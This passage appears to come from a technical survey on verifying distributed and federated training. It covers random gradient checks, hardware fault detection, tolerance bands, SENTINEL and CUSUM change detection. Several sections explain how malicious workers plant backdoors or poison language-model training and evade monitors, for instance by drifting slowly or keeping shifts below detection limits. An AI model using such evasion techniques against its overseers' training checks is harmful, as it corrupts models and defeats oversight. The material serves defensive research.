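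In Gupta and Vaidya's scheme, the coordinator duplicates the gradients only in randomly chosen rounds and expels any worker it catches. Their efficiency bound, 1 − q · 2f/(2f+1) for at most f bad workers, also works in reverse: to keep the expected efficiency at 1 − δ or higher, the coordinator sets

q = δ · (2f+1)/(2f)

For f = 2 and δ = 0.01, this gives a check rate of 1.25%.

Such a low rate hardly protects any individual update. If both bad workers tamper with probability p, the chance that a round contains a false gradient and goes unchecked is (1 − (1 − p)²) · (1 − q). With p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, that is 9.7%, compared with 9.75% without any checks. The checks help by getting bad workers expelled, which takes about 2,000 rounds per worker at these rates. By then each has contributed about a hundred false gradients, and a run with a fixed end may not have time to recover. Gupta and Vaidya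 also suggest checking workers with a poor record more often.

In the meantime, BTARD limits the damage by having participants clip outlying gradients before averaging, so that no single gradient can move the model far. After each step, the random draw selects some participants as validators, who each recompute one other participant's gradient instead of computing their own. The guarantees hold even if the attackers cooperate and know everything except honest participants' secret keys and the workings of the random draw, as long as the attackers are less than half of the group.

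Gorbunov and colleagues tested BTARD on an image classifier with 16 participants, seven of them malicious. These seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step, and never reported one another when they served as validators. With one validator per step, the chance that the validator is honest and checks an attacker is 9/16 · 7/15, or about 26%. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With one validator and strong clipping, the model recovered from every attack except one, in which the attackers kept their false gradients within the normal spread of honest ones. Recovering from that attack required two validators, which used an eighth of all computation.

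An eighth is far above the running example's 1% budget, and the attackers were easy to detect because they attacked continuously. Gorbunov and colleagues also tried periodic attacks and found no significant difference. But a participant that sends one false gradient and then stops has a 96% chance of escaping a single validator, so clipping is the main protection in that case.

### Checking valuable steps more often

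A constant check rate wastes checks if some steps are more useful to an attacker than others. Ge and colleagues found that a false gradient moved the final model most when it came about 20% of the way through training for the language model RoBERTa and about 10% for GPT-2. They propose giving each step t its own check rate q_t while keeping the expected number of checks the same. The chance of catching at least one of a fixed set of false steps is then one minus the product of (1 − q_t) over those steps.

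A coordinator that checks each step of a 10,000-step run with a probability of 1% makes 100 checks on average. If an attacker needs 50 false steps in the most sensitive tenth of the run, the coordinator has a 39% chance of catching it. Assigning half of the checks to that tenth raises the rate there to 5% and the chance of detection to 92%. The rate elsewhere falls to 0.56%, which gives only a 24% chance of catching 50 false steps. The attacker might therefore move its attack to the less sensitive steps and make up for the weaker effect with more false steps.

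The coordinator can make the check rate q_t proportional to the value of a false step at t, so that the attacker gains nothing by tampering with different steps. At low check rates, the chance of escape depends almost entirely on the sum of the check rates over the tampered steps. An attacker that wants a given total effect therefore looks for the steps with the most effect per unit of added risk. With proportional rates, that ratio is the same at every step. The rates can be public as long as the individual draws stay secret.

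The values are hard to know. Ge and colleagues give only the formula and used a constant check rate in all their experiments. Their estimates of the sensitive phase come from attacks that aim at a more accurate model, and a backdoor might work best at a different time. If the coordinator guesses wrong, it will have lowered its check rate when the attack takes place.

A verifier can also concentrate its checks on part of the model. Poisoned data have to enter through the first layers, so Jin and colleagues suggest checking the blocks there. They calculated how often checks would catch a provider that poisons a tenth of the training examples for Llama-3.1-8B. Checking 20% of all blocks at random would catch the provider 36% of the time. Half as many checks, all on the blocks where data enter, would catch it 98% of the time. Checking only those blocks would miss a provider that tampers with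 later layers.

### The best interval for hardware faults

For hardware errors, the coordinator can estimate how often they occur and choose the interval that wastes the least time. This method comes from scientific computing, where *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2018) analyses silent errors.

Suppose errors occur on average once every M hours. Every T hours the coordinator runs a check and, if it passes, saves a checkpoint. Together these take V hours. Checking and saving then use up a fraction V/T of the time. When an error occurs, the next check finds it and the run returns to the last checkpoint, which loses the whole period of T hours. With one error every M hours, this adds T/M. The total fraction lost is

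L(T) = V/T + T/M

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative, −V/T² + 1/M, to zero gives

T = √(MV)

and the loss at that interval is 2√(V/M).

Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, a rate that would mean one every 194 hours on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. If a check and a checkpoint together take five minutes, the best interval is √(194 · 5/60), or about 4 hours. The cluster would then lose about 4% of its time, half to checks and checkpoints and half to redoing work after errors. Fasi and colleagues note that the mean time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of processors. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would therefore have an error every 19 hours and lose about 13% of its time even at its best interval of 76 minutes.

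An inaccurate estimate of M does limited harm. On the 10,000-GPU cluster, checking every two hours or every eight raises the loss from 4.1% to 5.2%. Errors that stop the run immediately waste less time, only half a period on average. The second term then becomes T/(2M), and the best interval is √(2MV), a formula that Aupy and colleagues credit to Young. For the same cluster, that interval is 5.7 hours and the loss is 2.9%.

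The calculation ignores restart time and assumes that a five-minute check can find any error from the past four hours. Replaying five minutes of training can't do that in general, but it can find a chip that is still faulty, so the assumption is more reasonable for permanent defects than for one-off errors. If each check finds a lasting fault only with probability d, the run loses T/d hours per fault on average, and the best interval shrinks to √(dMV). For d = 0.5, the coordinator should check every 2.8 hours and would lose 5.9%.

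Imperfect checks also let the coordinator save corrupted checkpoints, so it has to keep older ones. Aupy and colleagues calculate the risk that a ten-day job loses all its clean checkpoints. Their example machine keeps its last three checkpoints, has an error every 8.8 hours and detects it about 18 minutes later on average. If a checkpoint takes ten minutes, the best interval is about 100 minutes and the risk is 0.04%. If a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval drops below 35 minutes and the risk rises to one half, because three checkpoints cover a much shorter time. Lengthening the interval to 111 minutes reduces the risk to 0.01%, but increases the time lost from just under 10% to 15%.

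If checks take much less time than checkpoints, the coordinator can run several checks per checkpoint and find errors sooner. With k equally spaced checks per checkpoint, an error wastes an average of (k+1)/(2k) of the time between checkpoints, so using two checks instead of one reduces the average loss from the whole interval to three quarters of it. In the example, if a check takes one minute and a checkpoint takes four, running two checks per checkpoint lowers the total loss from 4.1% to 3.9%.

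### Meta's scheduled hardware tests

Meta runs two scheduled testing programmes for silent data corruption across its data centres. Both give processors calculations with known answers instead of replaying training. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) compares the two programmes using about three years of results for one family of processor defects.

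Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of service for maintenance, such as a software upgrade or a repair. Its tests can run for minutes and push the processor hard because the machines aren't running users' work. But the timing depends on maintenance, so some machines get far more testing than others. Covering the whole fleet took five to six months. Ripple tests machines during normal work, in bursts of at most a few hundred milliseconds. It runs about 2.5 billion tests a month, compared with 68 million over Fleetscanner's lifetime.

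| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| When it tests | during maintenance | during normal work |
| Share of known defects found | 93% | 77% |
| Found by this programme alone | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | about 6 months | about 15 days |

The percentages refer to defects that at least one programme found, so the true coverage is lower by an unknown amount.

Ripple finds defects sooner than Fleetscanner. If Fleetscanner takes six months to test the whole fleet, a chip that becomes defective at a random time stays in use for about three months before its next test. Fleetscanner also missed the 7% of defects that only Ripple found. Some defects appear only when a processor switches rapidly between tests and ordinary work, which never happens on a machine under maintenance. Even when nobody is trying to evade the tests, a schedule that always tests under the same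 conditions can miss the same chips every time.

Repeated testing is necessary because chips wear out. In one of Dixit and colleagues' experiments, a processor performed the same calculation correctly every day for six months and then began to fail. By July 2025, Meta had shortened Fleetscanner's cycle to between 45 and 60 days, but warned that this may still be too slow for some corruptions.

Meta also describes a scheduled form of replay for AI training, in which spare machines repeat training steps at random iterations. If the results differ, training stops. Engineers then investigate only the machines involved, while the others resume training with replacements. Replay finds errors that occur during training, including those that standard tests don't provoke, but it requires major changes to the training software and more data traffic.

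### Deterring an attacker

The formula for the best interval needs a value for M, and there isn't one for an attacker. A fleet of chips produces errors at a rate that the operator can measure and that doesn't change when the operator checks more often. An attacker's past behaviour is little help in predicting when it will attack, and the attacker may change its plan if the check rate changes.

The coordinator can instead ask whether cheating pays. Suppose tampering brings a gain G, the coordinator detects it with probability D, and a worker that is caught pays a penalty P. If the worker keeps its gain either way, it expects to earn G − D · P. Cheating is unprofitable when

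D · P > G

A few random checks can be enough to deter a provider that skips work to save money. A provider caught cheating might lose slightly more than the price of the run's 100,000 steps, through a withheld payment and a forfeited deposit. With ten single-step checks on average (q = 0.0001), skipping one step would then save the price of one step but bring an expected penalty of about ten times that. Skipping half the steps would save the price of 50,000 steps, but the provider would be caught more than 99% of the time, so the expected penalty would be the price of over 99,000 steps. Even skipping every step would bring a small expected loss. Ten checks therefore deter this kind of cheating about as well as a thousand would, if the provider cares only about money and the penalty is enforceable.

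A large penalty also falls on honest providers when a check wrongly rejects their work. In the earlier pricing example, ten checks had about a 4% chance of rejecting honest work at least once, and a thousand would almost certainly do so. A coordinator that relies on penalties should therefore check rarely, or repeat any failed check before imposing the penalty.

Deterrence is weakest when one or two false steps are worth a lot to the attacker. If a single tampered step plants a backdoor and q = 0.01, the penalty has to exceed a hundred times the backdoor's value. Few contracts could enforce a penalty that large, and an attacker that doesn't care about money may ignore any fine.

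In an open network, a ban may be the only penalty, and it does little to deter an attacker who can return under another name. Gorbunov and colleagues propose that newcomers compute gradients honestly for many consecutive steps before their work counts. A banned attacker then has to repeat that computation each time it returns, so a longer trial period makes the penalty larger.

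## Choosing what to monitor and setting the tolerance band

For triggered checks, the coordinator has to choose which quantity to monitor and how far it may move before a full check starts. Both choices are hard because these quantities are noisy and change during a run even when training is honest. A useful quantity moves much further after a fault or an attack than after a difficult batch of data or a change in the learning rate (the step size η).

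### Six signals

The table compares six candidates. The norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. Clipping, a common safeguard, scales a gradient down when its norm exceeds a limit.

| Signal | What moves it in honest training | Extra work | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | difficult batches, learning-rate changes | none, since training computes it | the workers, unless the coordinator tests the model itself |
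| Gradient norm before clipping | difficult batches, instability early in training | almost none, since clipping needs it | whoever receives the gradients |
| Global model norm | gradual growth of the parameters, learning-rate changes | one pass over the parameters | the coordinator |
| Size of the parameter update | learning-rate changes, the optimizer's memory of past gradients | one pass over the update | whoever runs the optimizer |
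| Similarity to the previous round | fast learning early on, new data at a client | one or two comparisons per client, and storage for old models | the server |
| Distance from peers | uneven data across clients | one comparison per client, or one per pair of clients | the server |

The loss is a poor trigger for hardware-fault checks. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, simulated hardware faults by flipping bits in a GPU's matrix multiplications while it trained small language models. Errors in the forward pass, which computes the loss, sometimes caused small spikes in the loss that vanished at the next step, but healthy training produces similar spikes. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did more harm, yet the loss rose only gradually, after the bad update had entered the model.

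The gradient norm reacted much more strongly. It stayed near 2 in most runs, but errors in the backward pass could push it to between 100 and 10^19, or to infinity. The coordinator has to measure it before clipping, because clipping with a limit of 1 reduces norms of 2 and 10^19 alike to 1. If the norm is infinite, clipping multiplies the gradient by zero and the step is wasted. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that in distributed training, one faulty machine could waste a step for every other machine this way. They don't treat a jump in the gradient norm as proof of a fault, however, because it also jumps in healthy runs.

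The global model norm is steadier but much less sensitive. Suppose the model's norm is 200 and an update's norm is 1. If the update points in the same direction as the parameters, the model norm rises to 201. If it is perpendicular to them, as a random update to a large model nearly is, the norm rises only to 200.0025. This monitor can therefore catch someone who scales up a whole model, but it would miss most small changes.

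The size of the parameter update shows what the optimizer did with a gradient. Optimizers such as AdamW average recent gradients and divide by a measure of their recent size, so a corrupted gradient can also distort several later updates. In Altenbernd and colleagues' tests, which used AdamW, the update size jumped immediately after each fault, before the loss began to rise.

Measuring similarity or distance requires a separate contribution from each worker. Comparing a worker's model with its previous one reveals a sudden change, but a worker that has cheated from the beginning may look consistent. Comparing the worker with its peers avoids that problem and allows for changes that affect everyone, such as a lower learning rate. However, an honest worker with unusual data may stand out as much as an attacker.

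### Who supplies the numbers

A dishonest worker can report a false loss, so the coordinator is safer calculating the monitored quantity from something the worker must submit anyway, such as its gradient. The coordinator can also measure the loss on its own data, as Covenant-72B's validator does for a sample of participants. This takes a forward pass, which needs roughly a third of the computation of a training step on the same amount of data.

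Altenbernd and colleagues propose two places to run their monitor. Each machine can run it on its own gradient before the machines combine their results, which identifies the faulty machine and stops the error from spreading. This works if one company owns the machines and worries only about faults, but a dishonest worker could switch the monitor off. Alternatively, every machine can run it on the combined gradient. They then all reach the same decision, but the monitor no longer identifies which machine caused the problem, and averaging makes one machine's error harder to detect. Altenbernd and colleagues tested neither arrangement on more than one GPU.

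In federated learning, cryptography may hide individual updates from the server. The server can then monitor only their sum, unless the clients prove facts about their own updates, as they do in EIFFeL.

### Building the band

To set a basic tolerance band, the coordinator records the monitored quantity during a trusted warm-up period of training, calculates its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and afterwards accepts any value between μ − kσ and μ + kσ. A larger k gives fewer false alarms but lets larger changes through.

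A fixed band becomes outdated as training changes the monitor's normal level. An exponential moving average follows the level instead:

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · x(t)

Here x(t) is the new value and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the average reflects roughly the last ten values. A higher β smooths out more noise but makes the average slower to follow a trend.

Another method keeps a sliding window of recent values and uses their median as the centre of the band. The width comes from the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from that centre. Multiplying the MAD by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution.

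Suppose the global model norm over seven rounds is 200.0, 200.3, 200.5, 200.9, 201.1, 201.4 and 201.6. The median is 200.9. The sorted distances from it are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, so their median, the MAD, is 0.5. With k = 3, the band extends 3 · 1.48 · 0.5 ≈ 2.2 on either side of 200.9, from 198.7 to 203.1.

Now an attack pushes the norm to 206. This is outside the band and triggers a check. If the coordinator nevertheless lets the value into the window, replacing the oldest one, the two kinds of band react very differently:

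| Band | Before the attack | With 206 in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Median ± 3 · 1.48 · MAD | 198.7 to 203.1 | 198.9 to 203.3 |
| Mean ± 3 standard deviations | 199.1 to 202.6 | 195.8 to 207.6 |

A second value of 206 would still trigger a check with the median band, but it would pass with the mean band because the first attack has widened that band.

In this example, the norm also rises by about 0.27 per round during honest training. If the coordinator freezes the median band, honest training leaves it in the sixth round and causes a false alarm. A moving average with β = 0.9 also causes false alarms if the band still extends 2.2 on each side, because the average settles about 2.7 below the next value. The sliding median lags by only four rounds of growth, or about 1.1, so honest training stays inside the band.

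But a band that adapts to honest drift also adapts to drift caused by an attacker. Suppose an attacker adds 0.3 per round, so that the norm grows by 0.57 per round instead of 0.27. The sliding median band never triggers a check, even though the norm is 30 higher than it should be after 100 rounds. The MAD rises as the faster growth fills the window. For a steady trend, the band extends almost nine rounds of growth above the median, while the next value is only four rounds of growth above it.

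A band tied to a trusted reference would catch this attacker. If the coordinator uses a trusted period to predict growth of 0.27 per round and allows a difference of 2.2 from that prediction, the attack triggers a check in the eighth round. But if honest growth slows to 0.20 because the learning rate has fallen, the same band gives a false alarm after a little over 30 rounds. The coordinator can use the sliding band for sudden changes and the reference band for slow ones, and update the reference whenever a full check confirms that recent training was honest. Methods such as CUSUM, which add up small deviations, also help against slow drift.

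### Screening clients before comparing them

In federated learning, the server can use a quick test to decide whether to run a stricter comparison of the clients. Alhelou, Singh and Wang tried this in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT* with five Raspberry Pi computers, two of them malicious. The server calculates the norm of each client's model and sets the limit at the mean plus one standard deviation. In the second round, the mean was 38.3 and the standard deviation was 17.4, so the limit was 55.7. Two clients exceeded it, so the server switched from averaging to Krum, which adopts the single model closest to its nearest neighbours.

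The screening took 2 to 3 seconds, averaging took 1 second and Krum took 8. If the screening takes 2.5 seconds and triggers Krum in a fraction a of rounds, the average time is 3.5 + 7a seconds. This is faster than always using Krum only if a is below about 64%. In the Raspberry Pi test, the server used Krum in all three rounds after the first, so screening saved no time. Alhelou and colleagues report an average of 4 to 5 seconds, but this assumes plain averaging in 60% of rounds.

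Honest clients will also often exceed a limit of one standard deviation. Alhelou and colleagues found that the test reacted to changes in a client's data as well as to attacks. They consider this an advantage, because Krum then filters out the unusual model. But a reaction to changed data is a false alarm for a coordinator that wants to know whether someone is cheating.

Han and colleagues use similarity for the first test and distance for the second. Their first stage runs in every round:

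1. For each client, the server calculates the cosine similarity between its new model and the model it sent in the previous round, and between its new model and the last global model. For two lists of parameters a and b, this is a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
2. If any similarity is below a threshold γ, the server starts the second stage. Otherwise it averages all the models.

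In the first round there is nothing to compare with, so the second stage always runs. It works as follows:

1. The server calculates the distance between each client's model and the last global model. In the first round, it uses a Krum-style average of half the clients' models instead.
2. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances.
3. It removes every model whose distance exceeds μ + λσ, averages the rest and saves them for the next round's comparisons.

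Han and colleagues call this a three-sigma rule, but by default they set λ to 0.5, not 3. With ten clients, λ = 3 would never remove anyone. A single attacker also raises the mean and the standard deviation, so its distance can never be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. If four of the ten clients are attackers at the same distance and the honest ones are all equally close, the attackers are only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is still enough for a limit of 0.5 to catch them.

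The low limit makes false alarms in the first stage more harmful. If all clients are honest and their distances follow a normal distribution, about 31% of them exceed the limit of μ + 0.5σ. A false alarm would then remove about three of the ten clients for that round.

With a threshold of γ = 0.5 and four malicious clients out of ten, the system correctly identified whether there was an attack in at least 93% of rounds. When the attackers sent random parameters, the second stage removed all 400 malicious models over 100 rounds and no honest ones. In tests with one attacker out of ten, including two backdoor attacks, one of which used mislabelled training data, the final model's accuracy stayed close to that of a run without attacks. Han and colleagues also ran the system on 20 real devices, five of them malicious, though only for ten rounds of a simple digit-recognition task.

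To save computation, the server compares only the second-to-last layer, so changes to any other layer don't affect either test. In the default image network, this layer has 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters. Comparing so few parameters also makes it practical for the server to prove to the clients, without revealing anyone's model, that it followed the rules. Producing the proof took 33 to 100 seconds, depending on the network, and checking it took 3 milliseconds.

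All these results assume that attackers don't adapt to the defence. The server sends the global model to every client, so an attacker who does adapt can calculate its own model's similarity to the global model before submitting and adjust its attack to stay above γ. It can also multiply its whole model by ten without changing the similarity, so the scaling never triggers the distance test.

In a version for a workshop at the 2026 NDSS security conference, Han and colleagues drop this assumption. The server now builds the reference from the current round by averaging the half of the models that are closest to their neighbours. Attackers don't know the honest clients' new models, so they can't calculate their own scores exactly. The server also clips the models to a randomly chosen norm before the first test, and it compares all layers. In tests with 10 and 30 clients, with 40% of them using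 adaptive attacks, final accuracy was close to that of honest training. This is encouraging, but final accuracy doesn't show how often the trigger worked.

### Recomputing a step after a jump in the update

Altenbernd and colleagues' detector runs a real full check when it triggers. It recomputes the latest training step. The monitor is the size of the parameter update. For each group of parameters, the detector takes the root mean square of the update, which is the square root of its average squared value. R(t) is the largest result over all groups. The detector then measures how much this changed since the previous step:

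ΔR(t) = |R(t) − R(t−1)|

It averages ΔR over a warm-up period to get the baseline μ. It also measures any increase in the gradient norm G before clipping:

ΔG(t) = max(0, G(t) − G(t−1))

It recomputes the step if

ΔR(t) > μ / (α · √ΔG(t))

or if the gradient norm is infinite or not a number. The sensitivity α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value produces more alarms.

Altenbernd and colleagues settled on α = 0.05. With that value, if the gradient norm rises by 1, the update size has to change by more than 20 times the baseline to trigger a recomputation. The limit is twice the baseline if the norm rises by 100, and 200 times the baseline if it rises by only 0.01. If the norm doesn't rise at all, no change in the update size can trigger a recomputation. This prevents many false alarms, but it makes the detector depend on both signals moving together. Because ΔG is an absolute number, the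 same α could also be too strict or too lax for a model whose gradients are normally much larger or smaller.

They chose α by training the smallest model for 2,000 steps with a fault every ten steps on average. Higher values caught more faults but caused more unnecessary recomputations, while lower values let through enough errors to raise the final loss slightly. At 0.05, fault-free training produced no false alarms.

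They then trained three model sizes for 10,000 steps each. Faults began every 100 steps on average, far more often than in real data centres, and lasted one to five steps.

| | 60M parameters | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Loss with faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Loss with faults and recomputation | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Seconds per step without detector | 0.98 | 3.93 | 11.61 |
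| Seconds per step with detector | 0.99 | 3.95 | 11.68 |

Recomputation brought the loss back to its fault-free level at every model size. The monitor slowed training by about 1% for the smallest model and 0.5% to 0.6% for the others. Without the monitor, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. A false alarm adds only one step, much less than returning to a checkpoint would.

The test was favourable to the detector in three ways:

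- Altenbernd and colleagues put the faults in the two operations where they did the most damage.
- They turned the faults off during recomputation, so the second result was always correct. A defective GPU that makes the same mistake twice would appear to confirm the first result.
- The learning rate fell by only about 2% after its initial rise, because they stopped each run after a tenth of its planned 100,000 steps. Update sizes shrink with the learning rate, so a baseline fixed early would become too generous later in a full run.

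The detector also compares each step only with the previous one, so an attacker who increased an error gradually could keep ΔR small. Altenbernd and colleagues studied faults, not attacks.

### Judging workers by moving averages alone

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) penalises workers based on evidence from a monitor, without recomputing anything. It is designed for pipeline-parallel training, which divides the model's layers into stages and gives each worker one stage. Workers send activations, the outputs of their layers, forward to the next stage and gradients back to the previous one. Several workers hold copies of the same stage and process different data.

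Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages and relay every message, so they don't rely on anything the workers report about themselves. Verifiers need no GPU, and at Amazon's cloud prices each costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a GPU worker.

1. For the first 1,000 steps, only honest workers take part. Each verifier builds a moving average of the activations and another of the gradients, with β = 0.9 and 0.8.
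2. After that, it compares each worker's message with the moving average in four ways: the average absolute difference, a distance between standardised values, the share of numbers with the opposite sign, and the difference between the two distributions of values.
3. For each measure, it keeps the accepted results from the past 100 steps and finds their median and quartiles. It flags the worker if a new result is further from the median than k times the gap between the upper and lower quartiles.
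4. A flagged worker gets a violation, and the verifier replaces the affected gradients with the moving average. Five violations lead to a ban, and 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. A result 100 times over the limit leads to an immediate ban.

The starting value of k for activations is 1.5, which would flag about 4% of normally distributed results. The verifier therefore adjusts k towards a target false-positive rate, which in the main experiments was 0.01% for activations and 0.1% for gradients. With eight workers per stage, the window holds 800 results, so both targets allow less than one result outside the band. The verifier therefore widens the band until it includes all 800 or until it has made ten adjustments. Flagged results never enter the window, so these targets don't measure how often the verifier flags honest workers' results.

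If a verifier flags more than half of the workers in a stage, it treats this as a change in the training itself and drops the accusations. This protects honest workers from false accusations when the data shifts suddenly, but only if attackers are a minority in every stage.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL by training a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers. A quarter of the workers in most stages were malicious, though only some attacked at the same time. The table shows some of the results on one dataset, where the loss without any attack was 3.82. Precision is the share of accused workers that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that the system caught.

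| Attack | Precision | Recall | Average steps until ban | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random activations | 100% | 100% | 6 | 3.83 | 7.78 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 89% | 100% | 13 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 85% | 92% | 15 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradient noise within the usual range | 100% | 79% | 211 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Flipped signs in 1% of gradient values | 0% | 0% | never | 3.99 | 3.98 |

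The flipped signs that SENTINEL missed raised the loss by 0.17. In the same set of experiments, doubling the size of the model lowered the loss by only about 0.10. This is a counterexample to Dolatabadi and colleagues' argument that the attacks SENTINEL misses do little damage.

Another experiment used a mixture of attacks, with three malicious workers out of eight in each of the 13 stages open to attackers. Precision was 83.7% and recall was 92.3%, which corresponds to catching 36 of the 39 attackers and wrongly accusing seven honest workers. About one accusation in six was false, although SENTINEL accused nobody in a run without attacks. The average delay was 78 steps. Using only one of the four measures gave worse results, with precision between 40% and 75%.

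The moving average was essential. When the verifiers compared workers with the current step's average instead, precision against delayed activations fell to 23%. The settings also didn't transfer perfectly between models. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL missed every worker that added noise to its activations, and most of its accusations against workers for sending delayed activations were false.

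One test used attackers who knew how SENTINEL worked. They kept their own moving averages and sent out-of-date versions of them, shifted towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught all of them without flagging anyone else. But the attack was far from subtle, since without verification it raised the loss to 7.78, as much as random activations did. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that the damage from attackers who stay within a fixed limit is at most proportional to that limit. SENTINEL's actual limits move with recent results, so the proof doesn't rule out an attacker who slowly widens them.

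An alternative to monitoring is to have a second worker repeat everything, which would catch every attack in these tests but halve training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second. On the dataset used for this comparison, SENTINEL caught 34 of 39 attackers in the mixed test and wrongly flagged three honest workers. With 37 workers flagged in 5,000 steps, replaying some of each one's work before banning it would take a tiny fraction of the computation that full duplication needs.

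## Weighing false alarms against late detection

Widening the tolerance band reduces false alarms but lets an attack run longer before it triggers a check. The detection delay for a given false alarm rate depends on how the coordinator combines readings from successive steps and on how closely honest training resembles the random noise assumed in the theory.

### One limit, two errors

Suppose the monitored value at each step is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the coordinator runs a check whenever the value exceeds μ + 3σ. An honest value exceeds this limit with probability 0.00135, so a false alarm occurs about every 740 steps. If an attack raises the mean by σ, the limit is only 2σ above the new mean. Each value then exceeds it with probability 0.0228, and the attack lasts 44 steps on average before it triggers a check.

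Moving the limit by one standard deviation changes both figures a great deal:

| Limit | Steps between false alarms | Steps to detect a shift of 1σ | Steps to detect a shift of 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ | 44 | 6 | 1.2 |
| μ + 3σ | 741 | 44 | 2 |
| μ + 4σ | 31,600 | 741 | 6 |

In the 100,000-step run, the lowest limit would cause almost 2,300 false alarms. Even if each check took only one step, the budget of 1,000 steps would run out before step 44,000. The highest limit would cause about three false alarms, but an attack of 1σ would go undetected for 741 steps. A limit on single values therefore works well only against changes much larger than the noise.

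### Adding up small deviations

A value 1.5σ above the mean is unremarkable, but seven such values in a row are suspicious. A limit on single values can't use this evidence, a weakness that Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call "information loss". The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the version for upward shifts. The coordinator first expresses each value in standard deviations from the mean, z(t) = (x(t) − μ)/σ. It then updates a running sum that starts at zero:

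C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The coordinator runs a check when the running sum C(t) exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k at every step pulls the sum down during honest training, and the best k is half the shift that the coordinator is meant to detect. Keeping the sum from falling below zero prevents a long quiet period from hiding a later attack.

Suppose k = 0.5, h = 4.77, and an attack produces the values 1.2, 0.8, 1.9, 0.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 1.5. The sum goes from 0.7 to 1.0, 2.4, 2.3, 3.5, 4.1 and 5.1, which exceeds h and triggers a check at the seventh step, although none of the seven values is 2σ above the mean.

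With these settings, false alarms are about 743 steps apart, according to an approximation that Bourazas gives for normal noise. That is nearly the same as for the three-sigma limit, but CUSUM detects a 1σ shift in about 10 steps instead of 44.

A textbook chapter on quality control, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the methods for shifts of different sizes. Both versions in the table test for shifts in either direction, which roughly doubles the number of false alarms. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

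| Shift | Steps until the three-sigma band triggers | Steps until CUSUM triggers |
|---|---|---|
| none (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4σ | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The plain band detects shifts of 3σ or more slightly faster than CUSUM, so operators often run both. The chapter also describes how to make CUSUM more sensitive after a restart by starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the time to detect a 1σ shift from 10.4 steps to 6.4, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 steps to 430. A coordinator could do this after removing a suspected worker, in case it removed the wrong one.

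An attacker who knows k can keep its shift below k, so the sum doesn't tend to rise. With k = 0.5 and h = 4.77, a shift of 0.25σ takes about 124 steps to trigger a check. The coordinator can lower k to catch smaller shifts, but larger ones will then take longer to detect.

### How delay grows as false alarms become rarer

If A is the average number of steps between false alarms, the best achievable average delay is approximately

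ln(A) / D

when A is large. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of a change one altered value provides on average. For normal noise and a shift of δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. CUSUM achieves this delay. In fact, Moustakides proved in 1986 that no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, recount. The proof assumes independent values and known distributions before and after the change.

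CUSUM's detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds only a little delay. For a 1σ shift, making them ten times rarer adds about 4.6 steps. With one false alarm per 100,000 steps, CUSUM still detects the shift in about 20 steps. A limit on single values would have to be set at 4.26σ to match that false-alarm rate, and would take about 1,800 steps to detect the same shift.

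The size of the shift matters much more, since halving it quadruples the delay. In a simulated example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, a related method took about 500 steps to detect a shift of 0.1σ.

The coordinator can use this relationship to choose a threshold. Suppose a run of N steps contains R attacks, each false alarm costs c steps of checking, and each step of delay means one step of training to repeat. The total cost is

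N·c/A + R·ln(A)/D

and it is smallest when A = N·c·D/R. For 100,000 steps, five attacks of 1σ and single-step checks, the best value of A is 10,000. This means ten false alarms in the run and a delay of about 15 steps per attack. If each check replays 100 steps, the best A rises to a million, but the delay rises only to about 24 steps. In theory, then, a coordinator whose checks are expensive can make false alarms very rare without much added delay.

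### Trends and correlation

Training signals are rarely independent from one step to the next, partly because the optimizer averages recent gradients. Bourazas considers a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 steps. If half of each deviation carries over to the next step, it gives one every 38 steps instead.

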